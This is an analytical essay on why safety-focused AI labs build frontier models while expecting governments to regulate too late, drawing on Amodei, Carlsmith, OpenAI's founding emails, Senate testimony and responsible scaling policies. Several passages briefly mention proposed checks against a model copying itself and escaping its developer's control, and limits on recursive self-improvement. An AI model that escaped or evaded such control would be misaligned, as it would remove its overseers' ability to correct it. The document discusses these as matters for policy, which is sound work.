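# Safety-focused labs at the AI frontier as a bet against government capacity

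## The argument and its assumptions about government

A safety-focused lab is an AI developer that says reducing catastrophic risk from AI is a main reason it exists. The term describes the developer's stated aim, not its record. OpenAI started with such an aim in 2015, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still puts it at the centre of its public case. Both build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Some of the people who warn most insistently about the technology are therefore also advancing it furthest. Part of their explanation is that they expect governments to regulate too late.

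Anthropic admits that its position looks odd. It writes in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its models, that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet it is building AI itself. It calls this "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. The company also grants that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

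The bet covers more than one company's products. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a letter on federal AI legislation. "Our theory of change remains the same today", he wrote, referring to the company's account of how its actions will bring about the result it wants (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) quotes the founding purpose as he restated it in the letter: to reduce the risk "for everyone in the industry" as well as in Anthropic's own models. A company doesn't need its competitors' cooperation to make its own models safe, but if it promises to lower the risk from their models too, it needs some way to influence them, and the surest way is law.

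### Four premises

Anthropic has published the pieces of its case in separate documents over several years. Put together and numbered, they come to this:

1. Someone will build powerful AI, whether or not any particular lab takes part.
2. Governments will probably not impose adequate binding rules first. Binding rules are legal duties with penalties, as opposed to promises a company can change.
3. A careful lab at the frontier makes the outcome better than it would otherwise be.
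4. That lab's practices will later spread to its rivals and into law.

If all four hold, a careful lab does more good by building than by staying out.

People rely to different degrees on the claim that someone will build AI anyway. In his November letter Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Only "infeasible" supports that claim. He bases his separate view that stopping or pausing is undesirable on the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, and his belief that a developer can build AI safely (he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise).

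Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character at Anthropic, does not share Amodei's second justification. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), written in a personal capacity, he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In his view, the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it instead. If an enforceable worldwide halt became possible, his justification would no longer hold, but most of Amodei's would.

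One worry is that the premise makes itself true, since every lab that joins because others are racing gives the others another reason to race. Carlsmith considers a version of this in which AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by racing whatever the rest do, although all would be better off if none did. Perhaps, then, a lab should follow the policy it wants every lab to follow, and abstain. He replies that some developers profess to want to charge ahead no matter what anyone else does, so one lab's restraint would not change their behavior. That seems right about those developers, but the reply is weaker when a rival joined for the same protective reasons, since two such labs could in principle stop together. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, and have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. They assume Congress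 can still decide whether such systems arrive.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay that deals mainly with the United States, gives the fullest statement of the argument about slow government. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In the several years that Congress can take to act, he argues, AI can go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He also argues that policymakers who looked at the systems of 2023 and 2024 saw something like a new consumer app and had little reason to want strict rules. Even if they had wanted them, he doubts they could have written good ones, because regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and the effects of a technology are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage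 them easily (the Collingridge dilemma). Rules written early might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers.

Because the premise includes the word "adequate", a legislature that quickly passed the wrong law would not refute it. Another difficulty is that the forecaster can influence the outcome. Anthropic judged that transparency was the right thing to ask for at the time and lobbied for it. A company that expects little from lawmakers and asks them for little helps bring about what it expected, even if the expectation was reasonable. Amodei says those early measures were not enough but felt like all that was possible. Outsiders cannot easily check whether more was possible.

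The oldest argument that a careful lab can do good, which Anthropic made in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is that safety researchers need to study the largest models. Carlsmith lists more ways a frontier company can help. It can set an example in how it tests for danger, publish safety research, show the public worrying behaviour in its own systems, argue for regulation with some credibility, and raise the alarm at the right moment. He weighs these benefits against the company's part in intensifying the race, making dangerous systems arrive sooner, and deploying them. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic than with it.

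That is an honest report of a judgement, but it is thin evidence, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He is less sure than he would like to be, and he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling commercial cost. He also notes that the comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company did not exist. They might be working in government, or at a rival, where their absence may now be making matters worse.

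The last premise is that one lab's safety practices push rivals, and later lawmakers, to adopt similar ones, which is called a race to the top. Anthropic's main tool for this was its responsible scaling policy (RSP), a published policy linking its models' capabilities to the safeguards they need. Other companies have similar frameworks under other names. An RSP consists largely of if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of capability, called a capability threshold.

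In a February 2026 post on the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that these copies would become industry standards or inform legislation. It had also hoped to take evidence to other companies and governments when a model reached a threshold, and to ask them to act too.

The bet can't survive on imitation alone, even though rivals can copy a practice without any help from the state. First, companies can stop imitating. A company can write an escape clause into its policy that lets it relax its safeguards if a less careful rival is ahead or about to be, so a single careless developer can loosen everyone's standards. Second, some safeguards are beyond what any company can do alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently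 not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became that dangerous, the world would see the danger and governments would step in.

### Too slow now, capable soon

Anyone who accepts the whole argument therefore assumes that governments are too slow to write rules before the labs start building, but relies on them to write rules before the labs finish. Critics can fairly ask why governments would be quick enough then.

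The two beliefs are compatible if they concern different dates. A developer has to decide whether to build by one date, and models become too dangerous for any single company's safeguards at a later one. The argument works only if governments miss the first date but act before the second. This might happen simply because time passes, since a legislature that takes five years to act could miss the first date and still meet the second. It might also happen because evidence accumulates, as models do alarming things, incidents occur, and people who dismissed the risk change their minds.

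Amodei relies mostly on evidence to persuade lawmakers to regulate. He argued that the right law in 2025 was a transparency law, which makes developers publish safety frameworks, test results or incidents without setting a required level of safety. Lawmakers would learn from these disclosures and, once the risks were clear, write binding rules for the worst of them. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks, and called for mandatory testing and government power to block unsafe models.

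The plan is coherent, but it relies on a prediction that growing danger will produce clearer evidence and that clearer evidence will produce action. Anthropic's own account of the first two and a half years is discouraging on both counts. In February 2026, the company reported that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished after more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly and turned toward competitiveness and growth. The company wrote that effective government engagement was not happening "organically as AI becomes more capable". Four months later, Amodei saw policymakers becoming much more open, though he still thought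 their early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

The scope of the argument depends on the gap between the two dates, and the labs help to set the later one. The gap therefore depends partly on pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Pacing matters most for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors that may in turn do the same, because this process could close the gap before a legislature finished its hearings. In a November 2026 letter, Amodei asked for a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He also asked for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to a lab similar to an employee's, who could shorten the delay between a danger appearing inside a company and a government learning of it.

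### What governments would need

"Government capacity" here means a state's ability to regulate AI in time, which consists of political will, technical expertise, legal authority and speed. A government can be strong in one of these and still be unable to act because it lacks another, and evidence of danger does not improve them all equally.

Will is the part that evidence affects most directly, and the American public already has plenty of it. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 elections, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. About 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly. Passing a law is harder, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, could veto it. Overriding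 him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the new Congress, so even a united party would need eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republican representatives. He thinks a bill could probably get 60 Senate votes but, at today's level of concern, not a veto-proof majority unless its sponsors water it down.

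Expertise is harder to create by passing a law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposed framework for federal rules. It finds the proposal most detailed on preemption, the displacement of US state law by federal law, and much vaguer on the questions everything else depends on, which are how to measure dangerous capabilities, where to set the thresholds and who would do the assessing. Most of the methods and institutions needed to answer these questions do not exist yet, and policymakers are responsible for building much of what is missing. A government could not simply hire people from industry who have the knowledge, because even Anthropic could not always tell whether its models had crossed a threshold it had set.

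A government that understands the problem and wants to act may still lack the legal authority. Anthropic has asked for regulation, but even the draft federal bill it shared with members of Congress would grant only narrow authority. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. There is a case for such limits, since a power to block products invites political favouritism, as Amodei's essay warns.

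Preemption also affects government authority, because it takes power away from the states. In June, Anthropic took the position that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal law at least as strong as the company's own legislative framework. It did so in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the summary of that framework, which was published alongside an essay of the same name. A weak federal law with broad preemption would leave the country with less authority over AI than it had before.

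Unlike the other three, speed is relative: it depends on how fast a government moves compared with the models. If the industry slows down, the government becomes faster in this sense, even if parliamentary procedure stays the same.

A frightening incident can create political will within weeks, but training assessors and drafting a statute that survives in court take years. If governments are to meet the later date, someone has to start building expertise and legal authority before the evidence is overwhelming, which is when, on Amodei's account, policymakers are hardest to persuade.

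### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises affect each other.

Let *g* be the chance that governments impose timely binding rules. With such rules, suppose the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 whether or not the careful lab enters the race. Without them, it is 0.5 if the lab stays out and 0.6 if it enters. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

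- staying out: 0.9*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*)
- entering: 0.9*g* + 0.6(1 − *g*)

where *g* may take a different value in the second line, because entering may change what governments do. Let *g* be 0.4 if the lab stays out.

| The lab's choice | *g* | Calculation | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0.4 | 0.36 + 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Enters and raises *g* | 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Enters, no effect on *g* | 0.4 | 0.36 + 0.36 | 0.72 |
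| Enters and lowers *g* | 0.3 | 0.27 + 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Enters and halves *g* | 0.2 | 0.18 + 0.48 | 0.66 |

The lab's own carefulness accounts for a gain of 0.06, the difference between staying out and entering with no effect on *g*. Its effect on regulation can increase that gain by half or cancel it entirely. So the case for entry depends largely on whether entry helps or hinders regulation.

With these numbers, the lab can halve the chance of binding rules and still break even. That margin depends heavily on how much good the lab does when there are no rules. Lowering the 0.6 to 0.52 raises the break-even value of *g* from 0.2 to about 0.37, so entry becomes a mistake if it reduces the chance of binding rules by little more than three percentage points.

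Whether entry does net harm also depends on how capable governments were to begin with. Going back to 0.6, entry can lower *g* by as much as (1 − *g*)/3 before it does net harm. That is 0.2 when *g* starts at 0.4, but only 0.1 when it starts at 0.7. If *g* starts at 0.25 or below, entry cannot do net harm, even if it destroys every chance of regulation. If a lab is pessimistic about government, then, the complaint that it is obstructing regulation barely weakens its case for building, which is a good reason to examine the pessimism closely. Suppose a lab enters because it believes *g* is 0.2, when the true figure is 0.7 and its entry lowers it to 0.5. Entering gives 0.75, whereas staying out would have given 0.78.

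Entry could plausibly raise or lower *g*, and which it does is an empirical question. A frontier lab can show lawmakers what its models do and give them a tested practice to copy. But it can also reassure them that the industry has the risks under control, or lobby for weaker rules than it might have accepted. Even sincere support for regulation may backfire if people take it for self-interest. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

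Among other things, the example leaves out timing and differences between rules. A new competitor at the frontier may make powerful AI arrive sooner. Shorter timelines would lower *g*, because legislators would have fewer years to act, and would probably lower the 0.5 and the 0.6 as well, because safety researchers would also have fewer years. A lab that helps write the rules may turn a 0.9 law into a 0.95 law or a 0.7 law, but the example treats all of these as the same.

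The calculation also leaves out profit, which distorts the inputs as much as the result. Anthropic says commercial success is central to its mission because revenue pays for frontier research and gives it influence over policy and industry norms. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Carlsmith, who decided to accept equity in the company for the time being, acknowledges that staff who hold equity lose money when they choose safety over sales, and that leaders have both the most equity and the most influence. The 0.6 estimate depends on the lab staying careful under that pressure. It also has to account for the possibility that the careful lab causes the catastrophe itself, which Carlsmith thinks is a serious risk. Most of the people best placed to estimate these figures, because they know the models and talk to lawmakers, gain if the answer is to build.

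## 2015 to mid-2023: OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they build

When OpenAI and Anthropic first explained why they were building AI, OpenAI's founders argued mainly that somebody else would build it anyway, and Anthropic argued mainly that safety researchers had to work on the largest models. Neither gave slow regulation as a reason at the time.

The claim that somebody else will build AI is separate from the claim that governments will regulate it too late. A government might regulate every lab on its soil well and still be unable to stop a lab abroad. It might also fail to write any rules even if no labs were racing. But a founder who points only to rivals is also assuming that nobody will regulate those rivals properly, since good rules would reduce the need for a careful lab.

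### Altman's case for regulation

In early 2015, Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI and was then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator (YC), published a two-part blog post on superhuman AI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* he asked the US and all other governments to regulate its development. The second part appeared in the first week of March, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

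Altman proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how they built them, and that governments look for any other group that was training such a system or getting help from one. Beyond a certain checkpoint, regulators could require developers to work only on computers cut off from any network, have a human approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman wanted funding for groups that complied and a rule that the first superhuman system must do no harm to humanity, though he admitted that nobody knew how to implement that rule.

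Altman thought the United States government had broken all trust with the technology industry over the previous couple of years, so regulation would need a new agency. But he didn't predict that governments would be too slow. He expected superhuman AI to be decades away, and he wrote that people should be able to "figure out a regulatory strategy quickly". He doubted that a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead. He also thought governments would probably have more resources than any private company once they took the matter seriously. He twice thanked Dario Amodei for reading drafts, though that doesn't show that Amodei agreed with them.

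### Why he wanted a lab as well

Within three months Altman was planning a lab. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to say he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit structure so that the technology belonged to the world. He added that the lab would "aggressively support all regulation". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and in two OpenAI blog posts from 2024.

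Altman thought that nobody could stop AI, and in the same short email he assumed that governments might regulate it. He was writing privately to a sympathetic reader and had no reason to flatter regulators. If he had believed that they would act too late, this would have been a natural place to say so.

A month later, on 24 June, Altman proposed to Musk that they wait until the lab was under way before releasing the letter on regulation they had been discussing. Altman would explain in an accompanying message something like "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He had already published his thoughts on constraints in March, before the lab existed. He suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk agreed to everything.

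A delay of some months does little harm if the technology is decades away. Still, Altman was choosing to build first and ask for rules afterwards, with whatever extra standing the lab gave him. That is a reasonable way to gain influence, but by the time a founder asks for regulation, he has a company that the regulation would affect.

### DeepMind, and who would control the result

OpenAI's founders often worried in their emails about a rival, Google's AI lab DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the lab won. Most of the protections the founders discussed did not require government action. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman said he planned to write into the bylaws that the board must consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Greg Brockman, another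 co-founder, told a magazine's fact-checker in March 2016 that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders also feared each other. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led much of the research, and another co-founder warned Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people at most work. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes that power struggle as central to the court case.

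Government came up again in July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Brockman replied with a three-stage path for OpenAI. It would be a nonprofit until the end of the year, then a for-profit that also made hardware from 2018, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)". The public part of his email doesn't explain the last stage, but a government project sounds more like the state owning or running the work than regulating it.

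One weakness of the emails as evidence on this question is that Musk and OpenAI were fighting over money and control, so each side had reason to produce emails on those subjects. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* reports that the trial later brought out more emails, photos and corporate documents, piece by piece. A worry about slow legislation would have helped neither side's case, so it could be missing from the exhibits even if the founders sometimes talked about it.

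### The promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with and start helping any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

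OpenAI did not mention regulation in the Charter. It came closest when explaining why it had to be at the cutting edge, where it called policy and safety advocacy alone "insufficient". That was a claim about how much influence an outsider can have, and a company could believe it even if it thought regulators were quick and competent.

The promise could have mattered a great deal because it offered a way to end a race without a government, but it had obvious gaps. OpenAI would decide which rivals were safety-conscious, and it would have to estimate their chance of success, which depends on work that rivals keep secret. The promise also did nothing about careless rivals, the kind that worried the founders, whereas a law binding every lab would have covered them.

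In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. On 26 April 2026, Altman published a newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), without the clause. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious competitor. That may be right, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause in it. In the new statement, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This gives governments a part in a task that the Charter had left to the labs, but the statement has no triggering condition and no promise to stop competing.

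### Anthropic's reasons in March 2023

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023. The company thought AI might start to have very large effects within the coming decade, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI in that time above 10%. This timeline was much shorter than Altman's in 2015.

Anthropic based its forecast on computing power, expecting the amount used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold over five years. An increase of about 250 times had accounted for most of the large jump in ability between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. If Anthropic was right, a legislature that took five years to pass a law would be regulating models trained with a thousand times as much computing power, though Anthropic didn't draw that conclusion. It wrote that it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes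 it anticipated and "not the ones we hope for". It planned around the pace and didn't discuss whether a government could change it.

Anthropic's main argument for building large models was that safety research on small models could not replace research on large ones. Some of the worst problems might arise only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods behave as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will come only from work on large models. In a footnote, Anthropic added that buying access to another company's model wasn't enough, because some of the research requires developing the system in-house.

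This is a good argument for giving safety researchers deep access to frontier models, but a weaker one for founding another company. A government could in principle fund a public lab with its own large models, or require existing labs to provide the access. Anthropic must have thought such arrangements unlikely or inferior, but it didn't explain why.

*Core views* warns that rapid progress might set off competitive races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. Anthropic did not argue there, as Altman had in his email to Musk, that it should build because others would otherwise do it first.

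*Core views* gives governments their largest role in the worst of three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a great deal of careful work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's task would be to prove this and "sound the alarm so that the world's institutions" can prevent anyone from building it. The company warned that signs of this scenario might be sudden and hard to spot.

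Institutions that receive a sudden warning have to act quickly, against developers who may not believe it. So in March 2023 Anthropic was already relying on governments to be capable later, although it had not yet argued that they were acting too slowly. It was also planning the public commitments that became its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

### What Altman and Amodei asked the Senate for

Altman testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). He wanted companies to test models before release, and he thought the United States should lead but that "to be effective we do need something global", as DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* quotes him. In an exchange with Senator John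 Kennedy that HygoNews reproduced, he suggested independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a check on whether it could copy itself and escape.

The hearing opened with a warning about technology outpacing regulation, which came from the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, rather than a lab executive. He played a recording of a speech written by ChatGPT and delivered by a voice clone trained on his floor speeches (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

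Critics doubted that Altman was offering much. Soon afterwards OpenAI published a post on governing superintelligence in which it opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models below a significant capability threshold. The political blog Jabberwocking estimated that superintelligence was the better part of 20 years away and concluded that Altman was offering to regulate something that did not exist. OpenAI said in its post that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, so the offer was more serious on OpenAI's timeline than on the blog's. Exempting small developers is also defensible, since they are not building the most dangerous systems.

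But Congress was unlikely to grant the request soon. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that it would write sweeping rules, although European lawmakers were doing so. A company risks little by asking for strict regulation it doesn't expect to get. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) described the change from 2023 as a move between different worlds.

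Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, raised the obvious question himself, which was why he would develop the technology at all if he thought it so dangerous. He gave three answers:

- The benefits would be profound if developers could mitigate the risks.
- Giving up the technology in the United States would hand it to adversaries.
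- The best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a lab at the frontier is well placed to develop them and to warn of what is coming.

He didn't include slow regulation. His second answer applies the claim about rivals to countries. It explains why the United States should have such an industry, but the country would still have had OpenAI and Google without Anthropic. Only his third answer explains why Anthropic should be part of that industry.

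He then went beyond transparency and asked Congress to require that all models undergo safety tests and pass them before deployment. He wrote that because AI systems were so hard to control, such standards might slow development substantially, and that "this may be a necessary outcome". He also told senators to write policy for the technology that would exist two or three years later, when he thought models might be able to fill in the missing steps in making biological weapons.

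This is hard to reconcile with his June 2026 argument that policymakers in 2023 had little reason to want strict rules and probably could not have written good ones. In July 2023 he was giving them reasons for such rules and an outline of them. He did recognize part of the difficulty. He called the science of testing AI immature and asked for money to improve it, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in charge. But he wanted Congress to both fund the science and impose the tests, and did not suggest waiting for the science to improve first. His doubts about early rules seem to have grown afterwards. That is a reasonable response to watching Congress, but it means those doubts cannot have been his stated reason for starting the company.

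Amodei closed his testimony by saying he was confident the country could rise to the challenge, but public testimony is poor evidence of private doubt, because a witness who wants something from senators does not tell them they are too slow to deliver it. The senators were blunter about Congress. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the July hearing, Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asks whether Congress "will actually do anything" and complains that in his time there he had seen a lot of talk about big technology companies and no movement towards a vote. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, feared that the bipartisan mood would decay without quick action.

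### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The executive branch had obtained them without Congress, but they were non-binding, as Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) notes. The companies promised security testing, protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a way to watermark AI-generated audio and images, and public reports on their systems' capabilities and limits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some of the commitments provided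 for outside oversight.

The administration presented the commitments as a first step. In its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House promised an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. Blumenthal praised the agreement at the hearing but called it "unspecific and unenforceable". Amodei said that legislation could go further and that private action was not enough.

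The episode is mixed evidence about government capacity. The White House brought the main American developers to an agreement within months of the technology becoming a public concern, which suggests that it had some will to act and some ability to act quickly. But the agreement had no penalties, and the administration needed Congress to create them.

### Does a new lab leave governments less time?

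Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who testified beside Amodei, told the senators that human-level AI within about five years would be especially worrying because people need longer than that to reduce the threats. If he is right, a safety-focused lab that speeds up AI leaves less time to reduce them, and its own argument depends on having that time. Such a lab attracts talent and money and spurs on its competitors.

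OpenAI's first months fit this description. On the day of its launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the whole staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had added $100,000 to each salary the day after launch. By July 2017, Sutskever listed having the best AI results each year as a requirement for building AGI safely, and he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. OpenAI had been founded because Google was ahead, and it now gave Google another reason to hurry.

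Anthropic's founders had helped speed up AI development before they started the company. In 2019, several of them worked out the scaling laws, which showed that developers could make AI systems predictably better by making them larger, and the same team led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. This somewhat weakens the objection that Anthropic sped up AI development, because its founders were already advancing the frontier and their departure partly moved effort from one lab to another. But their departure also left two well-funded labs at the frontier instead of one.

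Amodei's Senate testimony allows a rough estimate of the time at stake. He said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates multiply effective computing power for training by about 6 to 20 times a year. If a new lab makes a discovery that spreads to everyone and doubles training efficiency once, every later milestone arrives about three to five months early. That is short compared with the years Congress can take to pass a law, but it is between a twelfth and a fifth of the two to three years in which Amodei thought models might help with biological weapons. If the lab also drives its rivals to spend more, it raises the yearly rate, so the time lost keeps growing.

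Anthropic took the worry seriously in *Core views*. It wrote that it must make every effort to avoid research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. On the morning of Amodei's testimony, Axios (2023) described the company as known for deploying slowly and carefully.

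Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is the best evidence for its reply, because the delay probably lost it customers. But the restraint depended on what other companies released. Anthropic explained that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. A lab that waits for others to catch up adds little to the public race while it waits, but it can't keep waiting once it means to compete at the front. In July 2023 Amodei told senators that Anthropic used its safety techniques in "state of the art models".

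Keeping research private also addresses a complaint from January 2016, when an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its work was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right in the short term, at least for recruitment. Becoming less open later reduces the danger of handing a finished system to someone reckless, but it doesn't give governments more time, because research published before then speeds up everyone from the day it appears.

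OpenAI has a different reply, which it calls iterative deployment. On this view, society needs to live with each level of AI before the next one comes, so early releases use up time but also teach people how to use what remains. The events of spring 2023 partly support this. Public concern about tools such as ChatGPT brought the chief executives to the White House in May and then to the Senate, but by the end of July it had not brought binding federal rules. By then, Blumenthal's subcommittee had held at least three hearings on AI, he and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal shield that protects social media, and seven companies had made promises that nobody could enforce.

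Amodei also argued that if the United States secured the supply chain for advanced chips and protected trained models from theft, it would have enough "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead. These controls would not address the race among American companies. For that he relied on the mandatory tests, which Congress had not yet written.

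## 2023 to 2025: Company safety policies written to become law

On 19 September 2023, eight weeks after Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests, Anthropic adopted its own tests in its first responsible scaling policy (RSP). The policy listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, and Anthropic promised not to train or release a model with those abilities until it had certain safeguards ready. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise, but Anthropic hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers".

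A week later, METR published the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then known as ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and had advised Anthropic on the policy. METR credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and thanked Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop and pitch the idea, for help with the framing.

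### From a company threshold to a legal duty

METR wanted RSPs to give the world "practice" for rules based on tests of what models can do. Using its example of biological weapons, and adding Anthropic's hope of taking its evidence to governments, the route to law looks like this:

1. A developer sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to walk a would-be terrorist through biology protocols in detail.
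2. It tests its models for that ability.
3. If a model has the ability, safeguards become mandatory inside the company. The developer has to stop users, including its own staff, from getting help with weapons. If it can't, it can't deploy the model, even internally. It also has to stop anyone from stealing the model. If it can't do that, it has to secure the weights as well as possible and avoid developing more such models until its security improves.
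4. Other developers adopt similar policies, and outsiders compare and criticise them.
5. Lawmakers require what the best companies already do, or something stricter, and use the test results to explain why.

METR thought it realistic that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong RSP within a few months. By following their policies, developers would settle many practical details, such as which tests to run, how often, and which protections each ability requires. Regulators could then start from working practice and hire the people who had carried it out. This would mostly help governments gain expertise, one of the four things they need to regulate AI in time.

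The plan was also meant to build political will. People who thought AI could be extremely dangerous and people who thought it was too early to worry could agree to stop development if tests found dangerous abilities and to continue otherwise. Karnofsky argued in 2023 that pausing under stated conditions could gain a much broader consensus than pausing immediately, and that this consensus would make well-enforced regulation easier to get.

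METR's condition was that the tests had to be accurate enough. When a test result is unclear, the two groups no longer agree, because one wants to stop until the developer shows that the model is safe, while the other wants to continue until someone shows that it is dangerous.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its RSP. He has since explained that he hoped lawmakers would treat company practice as a minimum and build on it if political will turned out to be strong, and that otherwise company practice might be the best protection anyone could get.

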